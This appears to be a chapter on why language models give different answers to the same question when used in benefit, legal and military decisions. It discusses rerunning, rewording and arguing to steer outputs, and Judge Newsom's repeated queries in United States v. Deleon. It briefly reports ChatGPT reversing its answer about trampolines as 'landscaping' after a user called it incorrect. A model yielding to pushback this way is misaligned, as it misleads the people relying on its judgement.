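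Some disagreements remain after a source check because the payslip is missing, for example, or the rule is unclear about which figure to use. A second person's judgement is most useful here, but it is independent only if they read the file before seeing the runs or the caseworker's opinion. This colleague can judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Neither the colleague nor the caseworker should quietly decide what an unclear rule means, because another office might decide the opposite. Whoever has the authority to interpret the rule for everyone should decide that.

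### Running it again until it agrees

People can also rerun a model until it gives the answer they already wanted. If the model recommends refusal on 20 percent of runs, the chance of getting at least one refusal is 67 percent in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89 percent in ten. The file would then contain a well-argued refusal and no record of the recommendations to pay.

This can happen without dishonesty. A caseworker who finds an answer odd may run the model again, and stop when the answer looks sensible to her. An office can build the same bias into rules that sound like reasonable double-checking. If it accepted refusals at once but required a second run to confirm every payment, the chance of payment on the caseworker's claim would fall from 30 percent to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If it instead gave every refusal a second run and paid if either run recommended it, the chance would rise to 51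 percent.

Arguing with the model is another way of steering it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, critics of legal interpretation by AI describe asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". ChatGPT said that it can. When they replied that this was incorrect and asked again, ChatGPT said that it typically does not. A rerun should therefore start in a new chat that doesn't mention the previous answer.

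Rewording the question offers even more chances to get a different answer. *Prompting from the bench* put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine formats, for instance asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". It found that slight changes could lead to very different conclusions, and warns that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this.

The office should fix the prompt, the number of runs, what counts as a different answer and a rule for ties before anyone sees an answer. An odd number of runs prevents a tie when only two answers are possible, but five runs could still split two for payment, two for refusal and one asking for more documents. Given the costs used above, it would be sensible to hold the refusal and check the file after a tie. Another run would be a poor tie-breaker, because it leaves the decision to a single draw.

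Extra runs are fine if the rule for adding them doesn't depend on which answer is ahead. An office could run the model three times on every claim, add seven more runs whenever the three answers disagree, and count all ten.

The log should cover every run, including failed and discarded ones, with the time, model version, settings, full prompt and documents supplied. The caseworker adds her decision and her reasons. Those reasons should be about the claim, so that the claimant can challenge them, as in "The rule uses gross pay, and the March payslip shows $2,150." "Seven of ten runs recommended refusal" is not an adequate reason because it only describes the model's output. An auditor can also use a complete log to check whether staff rerun the model more often after it recommends payment than after it recommends refusal, which the approved answers alone would not show.

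### Thirty answers in United States v. Deleon

A US judge faced a mild version of the caseworker's problem and published every answer from his experiment with language models. In *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would justify a longer sentence. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the court's decision but wrote a separate opinion, partly about language models.

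He had asked ChatGPT and then Claude for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. When he asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, which he admitted "initially spooked" him. He then opened ten new chats each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asked the question in each.

The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but in Newsom's reading they shared a "common core", that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some object. He compared this to surveying people in the street, who would explain the phrase in different words but mean much the same thing. He therefore came to see slight variation as a point in the models' favour.

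The answers didn't decide the case. They suggested that pointing a gun is not enough, and Newsom thought so too, but earlier decisions of the same court had held otherwise. He agreed that those decisions required the court to uphold the longer sentence, but thought the full court should overturn them.

Newsom had asked for a general definition, not whether this robber's conduct met it. In an earlier insurance case, *Snell*, he had asked ChatGPT a more specific question, about the trampoline. That question was closer to an actual decision, and repeating it gave a much less reassuring result. When the critics on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, put it to ChatGPT 100 times, they got 68 versions of "yes", 18 of "no" and 14 of "it could be".

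Grimmelmann and colleagues found one reason for this. They repeated Newsom's two trampoline questions with GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer to the second. That answer depended on how the model had happened to phrase its definition of landscaping in its first answer. If the definition ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it.

The critics' deeper objection is to comparing a model's repeated answers to a survey. Newsom's thirty answers came from three models rather than thirty speakers of English. The Volokh Conspiracy's critics call a model's varied responses "the opinion of the one". Grimmelmann and colleagues agree with Newsom that repeating the question matters, but argue that even a perfectly repeatable method may measure the wrong thing, as would a large and rigorous survey that asked breakfast-cereal eaters about the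 temperature of the sun.

The 68 to 18 split could be useful, as a defender of Newsom might argue, if splits between runs matched the divisions among ordinary people over questions like the trampoline one. *Prompting from the bench* compared its models with the judgements of 1,338 American English speakers on the same insurance disputes and found at best a moderate correlation. Nearly all of its models were open-weight and none is current, so newer models might do better. Until someone shows that they do, treating repeated runs as a survey of people remains a guess.

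The unanimous runs also didn't show how much courts disagree about the phrase. Another judge in the case, Robin Rosenbaum, counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun and four that don't.

Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, opposes widespread adoption for now but expects judges to use models more and recommends ways to do it. An article in Lawfare objects that relying on models would hand part of a judge's job to private companies, which may have reasons to influence the results. An insurance-law article in Colorado Lawyer (2026) praises the *Snell* opinion as "remarkable" and "lucid". Newsom himself wanted models only to supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools, and wrote that he was "happy to be shouted down".

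His record-keeping is a better precedent than his survey argument. He used the same words in a fresh chat each time, named the models and printed all 30 answers with the date, so anyone who doubts the common core can check it against them. The main weakness is that he chose the number of runs after seeing three answers.

### Is it fair to leave a claim to chance?

Suppose two claimants have identical files, and the office pays one and refuses the other because the model gave a different answer on each run. The refused claimant can fairly ask why the office treated her worse, and the office would have no reason to give her.

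Making the model deterministic would give both claimants the same answer, but it wouldn't fully resolve her complaint. Yorke describes research on predictive multiplicity, in which models with similar overall accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same person. Marx and colleagues showed that this happens with competing classifiers. If the office could just as reasonably have bought another tool that would have approved her claim, she was unlucky in its choice, even though the tool it bought always gives the same answer. Frohnapfel and colleagues connect such conflicts to the accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act and propose information that providers could give to the organisations using their systems.

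Decision makers may also have a reason to keep some randomness. Suppose ten landlords each have ten subsidised flats and the same hundred equally qualified applicants. If all ten use one fixed model that ranks people by trivial differences between their forms, the same ninety people could lose every time. If each landlord draws lots separately, every applicant has about a 65 percent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The lotteries prevent one arbitrary ranking from shutting the same people out everywhere, although they don't create more flats.

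This argument applies when goods are scarce and claims are equally strong, but not to the caseworker's claimant, who either meets the income rule or doesn't. If she meets it, the office owes her the money, and giving her a 30 percent chance of getting it doesn't meet that obligation. The caseworker can settle the question by checking her payslip, so a draw is unnecessary.

A model's variation differs from a fair lottery, in which everyone knows there is a draw and has the same odds. A model's odds are hidden and can depend on details that should be irrelevant. When Grimmelmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the divorce dispute, it immediately chose the second filing date 18 percent of the time if Mark was paying Jennie, and 49 percent of the time if Jennie was paying Mark. If that happened with benefit claims, some claimants would face worse odds because of their names, which is a more serious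 wrong than bad luck. An office can check for this by changing only the name on a set of files and comparing how often the model gives each answer over many runs.

Caseworkers' decisions vary too, so it would be unreasonable to demand that an office remove chance entirely. But an office that has seen the model give conflicting answers on a claim knows that chance is affecting that claim, and it can usually reduce the effect simply by checking the source. If several people seem equally entitled to something scarce, the office should confirm that they are and then hold an open lottery.

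### A procedure for different stakes

How much of this is worth doing depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

For irreversible decisions, the threshold for acting is higher than most models can support. If attacking the wrong target is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, a commander should attack only if the probability that the target is right exceeds 99 percent. To show with reasonable confidence that unanimous runs are wrong less than 1 percent of the time, the unit would need about 300 comparable past cases without an error, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would make no errors in 300 cases only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). CSET notes that combat data is scarce. It also warns that questions such as what the enemy will do involve uncertainty that nobody can eliminate. More runs will not remove it. CSET recommends that commanders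 decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use such a system.

| | Low stakes and easy to undo | Medium stakes | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sending a letter to the right department | Refusing a benefit | A military strike or an amputation |
| Before the first run | Allow one run and choose how many outputs to spot-check | Fix the prompt, number of runs, tie rule and cost threshold | Decide whether to use the model at all, and who can stop the action |
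| If the answers differ | Use either one and correct it if it turns out wrong | Check the source, and hold any refusal until someone has done so | Wait if waiting is safe, and look for evidence that doesn't come from the model |
| If the answers agree | Carry on | Check the evidence before any refusal, and sample the payments | Don't treat agreement as permission |
| Who decides | The clerk on duty | The caseworker, or a senior official if the rule is unclear | Two qualified people who each judge the case before seeing the runs |
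| What to record | The output and model version | Every run, the version and the reasons | The same, plus any disagreement between the two people |

A decision maker should weigh the harm that delay could cause along with the other risks. For example, a surgeon who puts off operating on a bleeding patient may do irreversible harm. If there is no time for two separate judgements, one qualified person has to decide on the evidence available, and someone should review the case afterwards.

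For the caseworker's claim, the work in the middle column might take ten minutes. She opens the income rule, finds that it uses gross pay, and sees on the payslip that the claimant earned more than the limit. She refuses the claim and gives that as the reason, as she would have if seven runs had recommended payment.
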